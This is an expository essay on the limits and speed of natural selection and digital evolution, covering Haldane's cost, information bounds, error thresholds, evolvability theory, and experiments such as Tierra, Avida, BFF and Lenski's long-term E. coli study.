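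Selection gains this information through deaths. If a share *p* of a population of *N* carries a useful variant, and a fraction *s* of the others die each generation for lack of it, then *s*(1 − *p*)*N* deaths per generation help the variant spread. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane added up these deaths over the whole spread of a variant. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) explain in *Substitution load revisited* that the total for organisms with one copy of each gene is about *N* × ln(1/*p*₀), where *p*₀ is the variant's starting frequency. The total doesn't depend on the strength of selection, because stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but takes fewer generations. For the bacteria, the total is about seven times the size of the population.

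De Vladar and Barton (2011) point out in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* that Kimura noticed Haldane's cost and the information gained are the same quantity. The two logarithms differ only by a constant factor, so each bit requires about 0.69*N* deaths, whatever the variant does.

A population can lose only so many members each generation without shrinking, which limits how fast selection can work. If each parent has *k* offspring and the population stays the same size, a variant can become at most *k* times as common in one generation. With two offspring each, resistant bacteria that start as 1 in 1,024 of the population need at least ten generations to replace the rest, which is one bit per generation. In general, the limit is log2(*k*) bits per generation.

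Haldane guessed that selection could account for only about 10 percent of deaths over the long run, and concluded that a species could replace one gene variant with another only once every 300 generations. Later biologists calculated from limits on the number of offspring and got 97 generations for a variant that starts at a frequency of 1 in 10,000. Proteins seemed to have changed much faster than Haldane's limit allowed. This puzzle, known as Haldane's dilemma, led Kimura to propose that most changes in proteins give no advantage and spread by chance.

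The 10 percent figure was little more than a guess. Matheson and colleagues checked it against data on 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, in eight environments. In every environment, selection accounted for much more than 10 percent of deaths. The experimental conditions were not natural, so the result does not give a new limit for wild plants. They argue that there is no general formula for the limit, because the limit depends on whether selection acts before or after crowding has thinned the population.

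Kimura estimated that selection accumulates about 0.29 bits of genetic information per generation. He calculated that higher animals have accumulated around 10^8 bits, or some 12 megabytes, since the start of the Cambrian period 500 million years ago.

### One bit per generation, or thousands

In 1995 Robert Worden derived a limit much like Kimura's and argued that it also holds for species that reproduce sexually. The limit is about log2(*n*/2) bits per generation for a species with *n* offspring per mating pair. The physicist David MacKay disputed this in 1999 with a model in which sex makes evolution thousands of times faster.

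In MacKay's model, a genome is a row of *G* switches, each set to good or bad, and an organism's fitness is its number of good switches. Every generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies. If the switches start at random, the number of good ones varies between individuals with a standard deviation of √*G*/2, which is 5,000 for *G* = 100 million. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 4,000 good switches in one generation. This is possible because the individuals that die have, on average, 8,000 more bad switches than the survivors, so each death removes many faults at once.

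Without sex, this pace soon falls to about one bit per generation, because copies of the best genome make the population nearly uniform and only new mutations supply further differences. With sex, each child gets a shuffled mixture of its parents' switches (recombination), which restores the variation that selection has used up. Gains of the order of √*G* per generation can then continue until most switches are good.

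Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, replied that MacKay's fitness function is too unrealistic to apply to any living species. Switches whose effects add up can be improved in any order, but an enzyme works only if its parts fit together, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails. In such cases fitness is more like a product than a sum, because one zero makes the whole product zero. He also objected that MacKay counted good switches in the genome without defining how much information they express in the body and its behaviour.

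Worden gives the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 percent. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at random is about one in 10^12, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of 4 bits that each add 2 percent. One individual in 16 has the first 4 bits by chance. At a 2 percent advantage, its descendants need about 130 generations to make up half the population, so ten stages take about 1,300. That comes to 0.03 bits per generation, and Worden sees no way for sexual reproduction to speed up this process.

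Worden's figure holds if each stage is useless until the previous one is in place, so that the stages must happen one after another. If each stage were useful without the others, sexual reproduction would let all ten spread at the same time in different families and then combine them, and the 40 bits would take little more than 130 generations. In his example, Worden therefore assumes an answer to the disputed question of how far the parts of a design can improve independently.

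A more general result appeared a month before Worden's reply. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare how likely each possible state of a population is with selection and without it. The information is the distance between these two sets of probabilities:

information = Σ (probability with selection) × log2(probability with selection / probability without selection)

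This definition covers partial success. If selection raises the chance that a gene is the better version from 50 to 60 percent, that gene contains a small fraction of a bit, and a thousand such genes can together contain many bits.

Hledík and colleagues prove that the information a population gains in one generation is at most *N* × *C*, or twice that with sex. *N* is the population size, and *C* measures in bits how unequally its members reproduce. If one half of the population has all the offspring, *C* is 1. Kimura's and Worden's limits correspond to *C* alone, so the new limit is higher by a factor of *N*. In a sexually reproducing population of 10,000 with *C* at a modest 0.03, it allows 600 bits per generation.

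A population gets close to this limit only when selection on each gene is weak. If every individual without a certain variant dies at once, the population needs one full unit of *C* per bit, as in the older estimate, because much of the selection only speeds up the variant's spread without changing the outcome. Weak selection on many genes wastes much less. In one simulation, 40 organisms had 1,000 genes that each affected fitness by 1 percent. Selection kept 88 bits in the population, less than a tenth of a bit per gene, with a *C* of about 0.001 per generation.

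So the limit of one bit per generation does not hold for all sexual species, but it is unclear how far real species exceed it. At 600 bits per generation, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened, since some selection was surely strong and some was later reversed. Genetic surveys show that many traits depend on large numbers of genes with tiny effects, a condition that lets selection add information faster. But those surveys cover variation in existing traits, and Worden's objection is strongest for new organs.

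The limit on the speed of selection affects estimates of how much new design a human brain needed. If brains gained a tenth of a bit per generation, as Worden supposes, 100 million generations of animals produced at most 10 million bits of brain design. The two million years in which human brains expanded would have added at most a few percent to that. Human intelligence would then be mostly a larger version of a primate design, and selection would have needed to add little to get from ape to human. This conclusion no longer follows if the limit is hundreds of bits per generation.

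The new limit also applies to evolutionary algorithms, where *N* is the number of candidates the program tests in each generation. Suppose a program tests 100 candidates and fills each place in the next generation with a copy of one of the best ten, chosen at random. *C* is then log2(10), or 3.3 bits, and the program gains at most 330 bits per generation. A program with a larger population can gain more bits per generation, but the limit per test stays at 3.3 bits if it still copies the best tenth. A design that needs a billion bits from selection would take at least 300 million tests, even on an ideal landscape.

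### Why average fitness can fall

A population that gains information does not always become fitter. The Price equation, which the American geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect copying. Let *f* be the fitness of each type, *f̄* the population's average fitness, and *z* any measurable trait. In the form that Harris uses, the change in the average of *z* over one generation is

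Δ*z̄* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + E(*z*′ − *z*)

The covariance term is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. In the other term, *z*′ is the average trait of an individual's offspring, and E is an average weighted by each parent's number of offspring. This term is the change caused by offspring differing from their parents.

If the trait is fitness itself and copying is perfect, the second term disappears and the covariance becomes a variance:

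Δ*f̄* = Var(*f*)/*f̄*

A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls. This is a version of what the statistician Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. It also shows that a population with more variation in fitness improves faster. But without mutation, average fitness cannot exceed the fitness of the best type already in the population.

Suppose that half of a population reproduces at rate 1 and half at rate 3, so the average rate is 2 and the variance is 1. The fast type produces three-quarters of all offspring, so after one generation of perfect copying the average is 2.5. If 40 percent of the fast type's offspring instead mutate into the slow type, mutation lowers the average by 0.75 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.6, leaving it at 1.9, which is lower than it started even though selection worked as before.

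At a mutation rate of 70 percent, the fast type would have only 0.9 unmutated offspring for each one the slow type has. It would die out despite reproducing three times as fast.

### Copying errors and broad peaks

The chemist Manfred Eigen studied this kind of loss in 1971, when he asked how long the first genomes could have been. If each letter of a genome has a small chance *u* of being miscopied, a genome of *L* letters comes through without an error with probability of about e^(−*uL*). A best genome that reproduces *k* times as fast as the rest survives only if *k* × e^(−*uL*) is greater than 1, which means

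*L* < ln(*k*)/*u*

The error threshold limits the length of the genome that selection can preserve. With one copying error per 100 letters and a twofold reproductive advantage, the limit is 69 letters. At 100 letters, only 37 percent of copies are perfect, so the twofold advantage does not make up for the losses, and random variants replace the original sequence.

*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* recounts how the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to mammals. He combined Worden's speed limit with a mutation rate of about 10^-8 per DNA letter per generation, and concluded that selection can maintain at most 10^8 meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes.

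Sex loosens this limit too. In Watkins's model, the information a population can maintain is proportional to 1/*u* times the logarithm of the population size without sex, and to 1/*u*² with it. At an error rate *u* of one in 1,000, a genome that has to be exact must be shorter than about 700 letters, but a sexual population can hold about 115,000 bits. It stores them in very long genomes where each letter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so no single error matters much. Hledík and colleagues find that for typical species, genome size would cap the information before this limit did, which removes the basis for treating Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes as a general bound.

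Mutation also affects which designs win. On a narrow peak in the fitness landscape, most mutated offspring land on the low ground around it. On a broad peak, they are nearly as fit as their parents. Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth rate of a population on a bell-shaped peak of height *f*max in a landscape with *d* dimensions:

growth rate = *f*max × [2 / (2 + *v* + √(*v*² + 4*v*))]^(*d*/2)

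Here *v* is the square of the typical mutation step divided by the square of the peak's width. For example, a two-dimensional landscape might have a narrow peak of height 10, as wide as the mutation step (*v* = 1), and a broad peak of height 5, ten times as wide (*v* = 0.01). The population on the narrow peak grows at a rate of 3.8 and the one on the broad peak at 4.5, so the population on the broad peak takes over even though its peak is half as high. With ten dimensions, the growth rate on the broad peak is 37 times that on the narrow one. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

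At high mutation rates, selection favours designs that still work after random damage, even if the programmer did not intend this. A programmer who looks only at scores could miss the effect. Programmers can lower the mutation rate, and software can copy itself exactly, but selection cannot act on a population without variation. The formula also assumes that mutations are small and reversible. Harris's model of self-designing AI drops this assumption, since its programs design very different successors.

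### Landscapes that selection cannot climb in time

The limits so far concern how fast a population's fitness can increase. They don't establish whether a path of increasing fitness leads to anything useful, or how long that path is.

Peck and Waxman's *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (2025) compares two extreme fitness landscapes. In one, every letter of the genome contributes to fitness separately. A population that starts from a random genome improves about three-quarters of its letters and always reaches the highest peak. In the other, changing any letter alters the effect of every other letter. The population then stops at the first local peak it reaches, after roughly ln(3*L* − 1) improvements, where *L* is the number of letters in the genome, or about 17 improvements for a bacterium with five million letters.

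On that hill, changing any letter is harmful, so selection protects the whole genome. A common measure of information counts two bits for each protected letter, which gives 10 million bits here. Yet almost all the letters are still the ones that arose by chance. Peck and Waxman propose instead to measure how much the theory of natural selection reduces uncertainty about what organisms will be like in a given landscape. By that measure, the second population has gained very little information.

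A population can also fail to reach any peak. In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev showed that on some landscapes even the nearest local peak takes exponential time to reach, meaning that each extra gene multiplies the number of steps, as in 2^*n* for *n* genes. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³.

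Some of Kaznatcheev's hard landscapes have a single peak and a short uphill path to it from every point. Selection acts only on the next step, however, so a population that always takes the fittest mutation available can follow a winding route whose length grows exponentially. On more rugged landscapes, where each gene interacts with as few as two others, no evolutionary process can find a local peak quickly in every case, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. These results concern the worst landscapes and do not show that the landscape for brains is one of them. Hard landscapes also have an advantage, because a population on one can keep improving for as long as it is run.

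In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee and colleagues asked how long a population takes to find a gene with a new function. On many fitness landscapes, the time grows exponentially with the gene's length, even when many different sequences would work and broad slopes surround them. It grows only polynomially if some process keeps producing starting points a few changes away from a working sequence. Gene duplication can do this by supplying spare copies of a gene that already does something similar. The search then consists mostly of repeated attempts from nearby, and failed attempts do not lead it ever further away.

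### Which rules can evolve

In *Evolvability* (2009), Leslie Valiant, a founder of the theory of machine learning, studied which designs blind selection can reach in a feasible amount of time. He treats an organism as a rule that gives a response to each situation. An ideal rule gives the best response every time, and an organism's fitness depends on how often its responses match the ideal rule's. Each generation tries a limited number of mutations, tests them on a limited number of situations and keeps one that does well. A class of rules is evolvable if this process gets close to whichever rule in the class is ideal within polynomial time.

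Valiant proved that some simple classes of rules are evolvable. Rules such as "respond when signals A, C and F are all present" form one such class, provided that every combination of signals is equally common. A rule that tracks two of the three correct signals does better than one that tracks none, so selection can favor partial improvements.

Parity rules are not evolvable. Suppose there are 20 signals, and the ideal is to respond when an odd number of a certain ten are on. A rule that tracks only nine of those ten is right in exactly half of all situations, because the missing signal flips the answer half the time. A rule that tracks the wrong signals also scores exactly half. The score therefore does not improve until the rule is perfect, and there are about a million possible rules.

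Someone who could look at individual cases would solve the same problem easily. Each case gives one equation about which signals count, and a couple of dozen cases are usually enough to work out the rule with school algebra. Blind selection receives only a total score. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvable rules are exactly those that a learner can find by asking how well candidate rules correlate with the right answers overall. This is a restricted form of statistical-query learning, in which a learner receives averages over many cases instead of the cases themselves. A programmer who reads the failed cases before proposing a change is not limited to such averages.

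### How learning can turn a needle into a slope

Learning can help an evolving population overcome a flat fitness landscape. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated organisms whose brains have 20 possible connections. An organism benefits only if all 20 are set correctly, and there are 2^20 (about a million) ways to set them. An organism with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none, as when Dawkins's program rewards only the complete line. If genes fix every connection, the full answer has to arise by chance, and shuffling genes to produce the next generation would probably break it up.

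Hinton and Nowlan let some genes leave a connection open. In the first generation of 1,000 organisms, each gene has a 25 percent chance of being correct, 25 percent of being wrong and 50 percent of being open. During its life, an organism makes up to 1,000 random guesses at the settings of its open connections. If it finds the right combination, it recognises this and stops. Its fitness is 1 plus 19 times the share of guesses it had left, from 1 for an organism that never succeeds to 20 for one that succeeds immediately.

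An organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed. Only about three in 1,000 start without one. Among organisms with no wrong genes, fitness now depends on how many connections are still open:

| Open connections | Possible settings | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |

Each correct gene halves the number of settings left to guess, so it helps even before the other genes are in place. Fitness therefore rises gradually as correct genes accumulate, instead of jumping only when all of them are correct. In the simulation, wrong genes disappeared within a few dozen generations and correct ones became common. Organisms did not pass on what they had learned, so the process was not Lamarckian. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin had proposed an effect of this kind, now called the Baldwin effect, in 1896. Some connections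 were still left to learning, because once learning takes only a few guesses, another correct gene adds little fitness.

The saving is smaller than it looks if one counts guesses, because a thousand organisms with 1,000 guesses each can make a million guesses per generation, about as many as there are settings to try. But Hinton and Nowlan argued that a guess within an animal's lifetime takes far fewer resources than growing a new animal. In software, learning likewise helps most when building or testing a new candidate takes much more computation than adjusting an existing one.

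### What faster computers can change

Biologists measure some limits on selection in bits per generation, so computers that run generations faster can accumulate the same information in less calendar time. At one bit per generation, a population would accumulate Kimura's 10^8 bits in about three years if it ran one generation per second, and in 28 hours if it ran a thousand per second. The number of tests stays the same, so the speed-up depends on each test being quick, and a fair test of a mind may take a long time.

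The error threshold depends on the mutation rate, which a programmer can set. Neither kind of limit gives a reason to think selection on computers must take as many years as it did in nature.

Faster computing does little to overcome the limits set by the landscape. At a million tests per second, a computer could try every combination of settings for 20 interdependent genes in one second, for 40 genes in 13 days, and for 60 genes in about 36,500 years. A computer a million times as fast could search 60 genes in 13 days but would need about 38,000 years for 80. Making the search practical on a landscape like this requires changing the problem by rewarding partial success, starting from working parts, using candidates that learn, or having changes proposed by a system that can identify why the last attempt failed.

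## Digital organisms: what selection has produced from simple programs

Since about 1990, researchers have tested what selection can build by running evolution inside computers. Many of these experiments use digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete in a simulated world. In most of the experiments, variations arise regardless of whether they help the program. The experiments differ in how much people supplied at the start and in what the simulated world rewards.

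### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with a memory of about 60,000 instructions. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks the program. Ray therefore gave Tierra only 32 instructions and let programs find pieces of code by matching short patterns instead of using numerical addresses. He wrote one organism by hand, an 80-instruction ancestor that only copies itself, and put a single copy into the memory.

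Tierra gives its programs no task and no score. The programs copy themselves, and a copy occasionally differs from the original. Once the memory is nearly full, a routine called the reaper deletes programs, starting with those that are old or make many errors. Programs that copy themselves in fewer steps tend to leave more copies.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions executed. One kind came from a single-bit mutation. The ancestor marks its end with one pattern and its copying routine with another, and the two differ in only one place. The mutation made them identical, so the organism measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much, leaving its offspring without a copying routine. Organisms in Tierra can run each other's code but not overwrite it, so the offspring used a neighbour's copying routine.

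Hosts then evolved resistance to these parasites, and later parasites got around it. Other organisms captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. This arms race took about a billion executed instructions. Organisms that could reproduce alone also became more efficient. The shortest had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor.

Nobody planned the parasites or the defences against them. But Ray had supplied the ability to copy and the rules that made parasitism possible, and the programs evolved only better ways to get copied.

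### Bodies and controllers

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred virtual creatures to perform tasks. Each creature was a set of jointed blocks with a control circuit, and both the body and the circuit could evolve. The first creatures were random. The program placed each one in a physics simulation for perhaps ten seconds and scored how fast it swam or walked, how high it jumped, or how well it followed a light. The best fifth of a population of 300 survived and produced the next generation.

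After 50 to 100 generations, some creatures paddled with flippers or swam like snakes, and others hopped or crawled like inchworms. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on 32 processors and tested at most 30,000 creatures. Sims noted that the controllers could be hard to understand, and that the method did not require anyone to understand them.

The search was short partly because Sims had chosen good components. The circuits could use 23 kinds of unit, including wave generators, which are useful for any rhythmic movement. One piece of genome could also describe a leg and its control circuit, and the program could repeat it along the body, so each leg didn't have to evolve separately.

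### How Avida's organisms evolved a logic function

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, asked whether blind variation and selection could build a mechanism that needs many parts at once. They used Avida, a Tierra-like system whose organisms live on a grid. Each run began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction organism. Fifteen instructions copied the genome and the other 35 did nothing.

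Organisms could earn extra processing time, and so reproduce faster, by performing logic functions on 32-digit binary numbers. The hardest function was EQU, which compares two numbers and outputs 1 wherever their digits match and 0 where they differ. The only logic operation built into the instruction set was NAND, which outputs 0 if both digits are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. EQU requires combining at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. With 26 possible instructions at each position, a random string of that length has about one chance in 8 × 10^26 of being that program, although other programs also perform EQU.

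The researchers rewarded organisms for performing nine functions. The simplest doubled an organism's processing speed, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Each run lasted about 16,000 generations of the ancestor. The researchers then repeated the experiment with some of the rewards removed.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
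| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, even though they tested an average of 21.5 million genomes, compared with 12.2 million for populations rewarded for all nine functions. Evolving EQU required rewards for simpler functions, but no particular one was essential. The researchers tried all 36 ways of removing the rewards for one or two simpler functions, and at least one population evolved EQU in each case.

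The researchers also traced the ancestry of one successful population mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at step 111, where each step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Thirteen of the steps that raised fitness added a new logic function, sometimes while removing a simpler one.

Two of the harmful steps cut fitness by more than half. One of them, step 110, destroyed the ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms had that damaged genome, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. To test whether the damage was incidental, the researchers reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU. The organism lost the function, so the harmful mutation had become part of the mechanism. A program that kept only the best candidate from each generation would have discarded that lineage.

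The first organism with EQU had 60 instructions. The researchers disabled them one at a time and found that EQU depended on 35 of them, of which 22 also served simpler functions. So the last mutation completed a mechanism that had mostly evolved through selection for simpler functions. In the 23 populations that evolved EQU, it took between 51 and 721 steps to appear. In three of them, it depended on a mutation that had been harmful when it occurred one step earlier.

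Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, so a test of the theory should include them. That is a good answer for biology, but for artificial minds someone would still have to supply the stages, and there is no simple count, like the number of NAND operations, for ranking the steps to general intelligence. The experiments that left out some rewards are more encouraging, because they suggest that an incomplete set of stages can be enough.

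### Programs that began copying themselves

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that can already copy itself. The mathematician John von Neumann and the computer scientist Christopher Langton also engineered their self-copying patterns. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts these with Nils Barricelli's work, in which such patterns arose from interactions between simpler elements.

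In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) used neither an ancestor program nor a set task. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, such as to copy a byte or repeat a loop. In each round, the computer paired strings at random, joined each pair, ran it as one program that could overwrite itself, and then separated the halves.

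Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in about 40 percent of 1,000 runs, and in a similar share of runs when the researchers switched off random mutation. Selection doesn't require a score in such a world, because a program that copies itself over its partner automatically becomes more common.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the first replicators came mostly from programs modifying themselves and each other, not from lucky random strings. Two years later, members of the same Google team revised that conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). The original experiment could detect a replicator only after it had taken over. *BFF* used a test that checks whether a single program can copy itself repeatedly alongside random partners, which allowed a comparison between the soup and generating programs at random.

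| Source of the programs | Average number tested to find a replicator |
|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions one program length apart. With that adjustment, random sampling needed about one-fiftieth as many programs as the soup. (The paper gives a factor of 25, which matches a count of interactions, since each interaction produces two programs to test.) Most of this advantage came from people who knew which bytes would be useful. Without their adjustments, random sampling was about six times slower than the soup.

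Interaction is still needed for a replicator to spread. Knierim and colleagues also limited how far longer copied sequences could form from shorter ones in the soup. Replicators continued to appear, but they no longer took over. So in this system the first replicator does not depend on a gradual build-up of parts, and it can arise by chance if a short enough program can copy itself.

SUBLEQ, another language tested in 2024, fits this explanation. It has a single instruction, and the shortest replicator the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes. A variant of SUBLEQ allowed a 25-byte replicator. No replicator arose in either language, even after billions of executions, although hand-written ones spread quickly when the researchers added them.

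These experiments are more relevant to how life could begin than to how fast software could evolve minds. An engineer can easily write a program that copies a file, so artificial evolution can skip this stage.

### Core War with a language model

In Core War, a 1984 game, people write programs called warriors that share a simulated memory and try to crash each other. Ray thought such programs were unlikely to evolve. Their language has about ten basic instructions, which become about 10^11 when the numbers attached to them are counted, and random changes usually break the code. Other researchers later evolved warriors by random mutation, mostly in versions of the game with a small memory.

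In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) at MIT and Sakana AI replaced random mutation with a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. They gave it a short manual for the warriors' programming language and told it to change existing warriors in ways that could improve them. Because the model's changes were informed, the results do not show what selection can do with blind ones. The researchers note that random mutation could replace the model, but that a model's prior knowledge can make such searches orders of magnitude faster.

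The first experiment evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, for 1,000 iterations each. Of the human warriors, 96 percent lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But a typical evolved warrior beat or tied only 28 percent of the human warriors, because it had adapted to a single opponent. Without evolution, warriors chosen as the best of eight attempts by the model together beat only 22 percent. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of selection, because evolution had far more than eight attempts.

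In another experiment, each new champion had to fight all previous champions. Over successive rounds, warriors got better at beating human-written opponents they had never faced, and one beat 80 percent of those opponents. Lineages that started from different warriors became slightly more alike in behaviour, while their code stayed as varied as before.

Change slowed in later rounds. Kumar and colleagues expected some slowing, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the growing list of opponents. Fighting only the latest champion avoids this problem, but it produced many more rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which warriors can keep changing without improving overall.

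### Why digital worlds level off

Evolution is open-ended if it keeps producing new and more complex forms without levelling off. Ray believed that Tierra had achieved this, but according to *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, researchers have long recognised that neither Tierra nor Avida is open-ended. On one of the paper's complexity measures, Tierra's ancestor scores 70, while the organisms listed from late in a run score between 26 and 44. Selection had made them better at copying themselves, often by making them simpler.

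In Avida, complexity can rise because organisms need new abilities to get the rewards. In *Is information a selectable trait?*, Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014) estimated how much information a genome contains about its environment by testing every possible single mutation to see which positions selection protects. Using the Price equation, they found strong selection for this information and concluded that it must increase in a fixed environment.

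But in worlds with a single niche, the increase stops once organisms have fully adapted to their environment, as *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) explains. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, organisms were performing all nine rewarded functions by step 306. After that, they could improve only by copying themselves more efficiently. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* cites the criticism that Avida's organisms do not interact directly, so people have to add tasks to prevent stagnation.

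Researchers have no single test for open-endedness. Packard, Bedau and colleagues distinguish several kinds in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019). A world may keep producing interesting new organisms and interactions, or organisms that are better at evolving. It may also produce major transitions, in which separate organisms become parts of a larger one, as single cells did in animals. It is unclear what counts as "interesting". One very simple model they discuss produces new entities indefinitely, but the entities are all statistically alike.

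In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026) evolved small neural networks on a grid. In their largest runs, up to 40,000 cells each had their own 44-parameter network. Networks copied themselves into neighbouring cells with random changes, and a cell died if its network's output fell too low. Survival was the only selection criterion. Life persisted for 1,000 generations in 20 of 24 configurations. In smaller runs with a high mutation rate, the number of different genomes rose while the cells' behaviour collapsed into one dominant type, so whether novelty appeared to continue depended on which of the two was measured. Jain and colleagues describe the changes as drift rather than adaptation and do not claim to have met any formal test of open-endedness.

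Biological evolution also fails some tests, because by several measures the fossil record shows almost no growth in complexity over the last 550 million years, apart from a large jump at the start.

The most common explanation for levelling off is that the environments are too simple. In nature, organisms are part of each other's environment, so a new species can create opportunities for others. Tierra's parasites worked this way, but only for a limited range of strategies. The predator-prey model in *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* goes further by making organisms evolve longer strings for attack and defence. It showed a potential for open-ended growth, although its fixed genome length of 2,048 limits that growth.

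Small populations and small brains may also hold evolution back. The computer scientist Alastair Channon tested this in Geb, a simulated world in which organisms with neural networks compete. As he raised the limits on both world size and number of neurons, the maximum complexity of the organisms increased, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the lower limit.

The way a genome encodes an organism also matters. Farmer and Belin thought that making self-copying programs robust enough to keep evolving was probably the central problem of artificial life. Tierra and Avida address part of this problem by preventing organisms from overwriting each other. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) notes that this robustness is built into the system, whereas living things have to maintain themselves. It is unclear whether open-ended evolution requires organisms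 that maintain themselves.

### The scale of these experiments

Digital evolution is fast in elapsed time because its generations are short. According to *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, a generation of 1,000 to 10,000 programs in Avida typically takes a few seconds. At five seconds each, 16,000 generations take less than a day, while the same number of human generations would take about 400,000 years at 25 years each.

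The resulting organisms copy themselves, exploit their neighbours, swim or compare two numbers. None is close to general intelligence, but the experiments were tiny. One of the Avida runs that evolved EQU executed about 11 billion instructions. Even if each instruction took 1,000 operations on a real computer, the run would have used about 10^13 operations. Cotra's estimate for the evolution of intelligence is about 10^28 times larger. The lack of minds in such small experiments is therefore weak evidence that larger ones would fail.

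Channon's result is a stronger reason for doubt. He found that complexity grew with the logarithm of computing power in one simulated world. If the same were true in other worlds, using 10^28 times as much computing power would add only 28 times as much complexity as a tenfold increase adds. Complexity might grow faster in a world with a richer environment or a better encoding.

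## Repeated runs and recorded surprises: how far the direction of evolution can be predicted

Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting evolved in it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that parasites and defences against them instead appeared the first time the program ran without crashing. One run cannot show whether this outcome was likely or a fluke. To find out, researchers have to run evolution again from the same starting point and compare the results.

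The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed replaying the history of life as a thought experiment in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He doubted that anything like humans would evolve again, and he regretted that nobody could run the experiment. Biologists now do so on a small scale, mostly with microbes. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould mixed up two versions of it. Laboratories have run both the version in which history restarts from exactly the same state and the one in which some early detail is different.

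### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. The populations live in flasks with a little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each culture into fresh medium, where it grows back a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample that they can revive later. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

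All 12 populations evolved higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells. Mutations accumulated in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same DNA letter. Half of the populations also evolved much higher mutation rates. Populations with nearly equal fitness on glucose differed a good deal on other foods. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species, and many showed the same pattern. Fitness repeated best, the traits behind it repeated less well, and the exact mutations seldom repeated. In some experiments, the populations diverged more sharply. For example, five populations of algae that evolved in air rich in carbon dioxide adapted in two very different ways.

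The most famous divergence concerns citrate, which is in the bacteria's medium only because it binds iron. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but one population evolved the ability after about 31,000 generations, or some 15 years, and its numbers rose several-fold. None of the other 11 populations had evolved it by generation 65,000.

The ability to use citrate might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations to be in place first. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008), Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this by restarting the population from samples frozen at different points in its history and letting it evolve again, thousands of times in all. Citrate users reappeared only in restarts from generation 20,000 or later, so at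 least one earlier mutation had made the ability easier to evolve. They were rare even then. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that the researchers found only a handful among the 40 trillion cells they tested.

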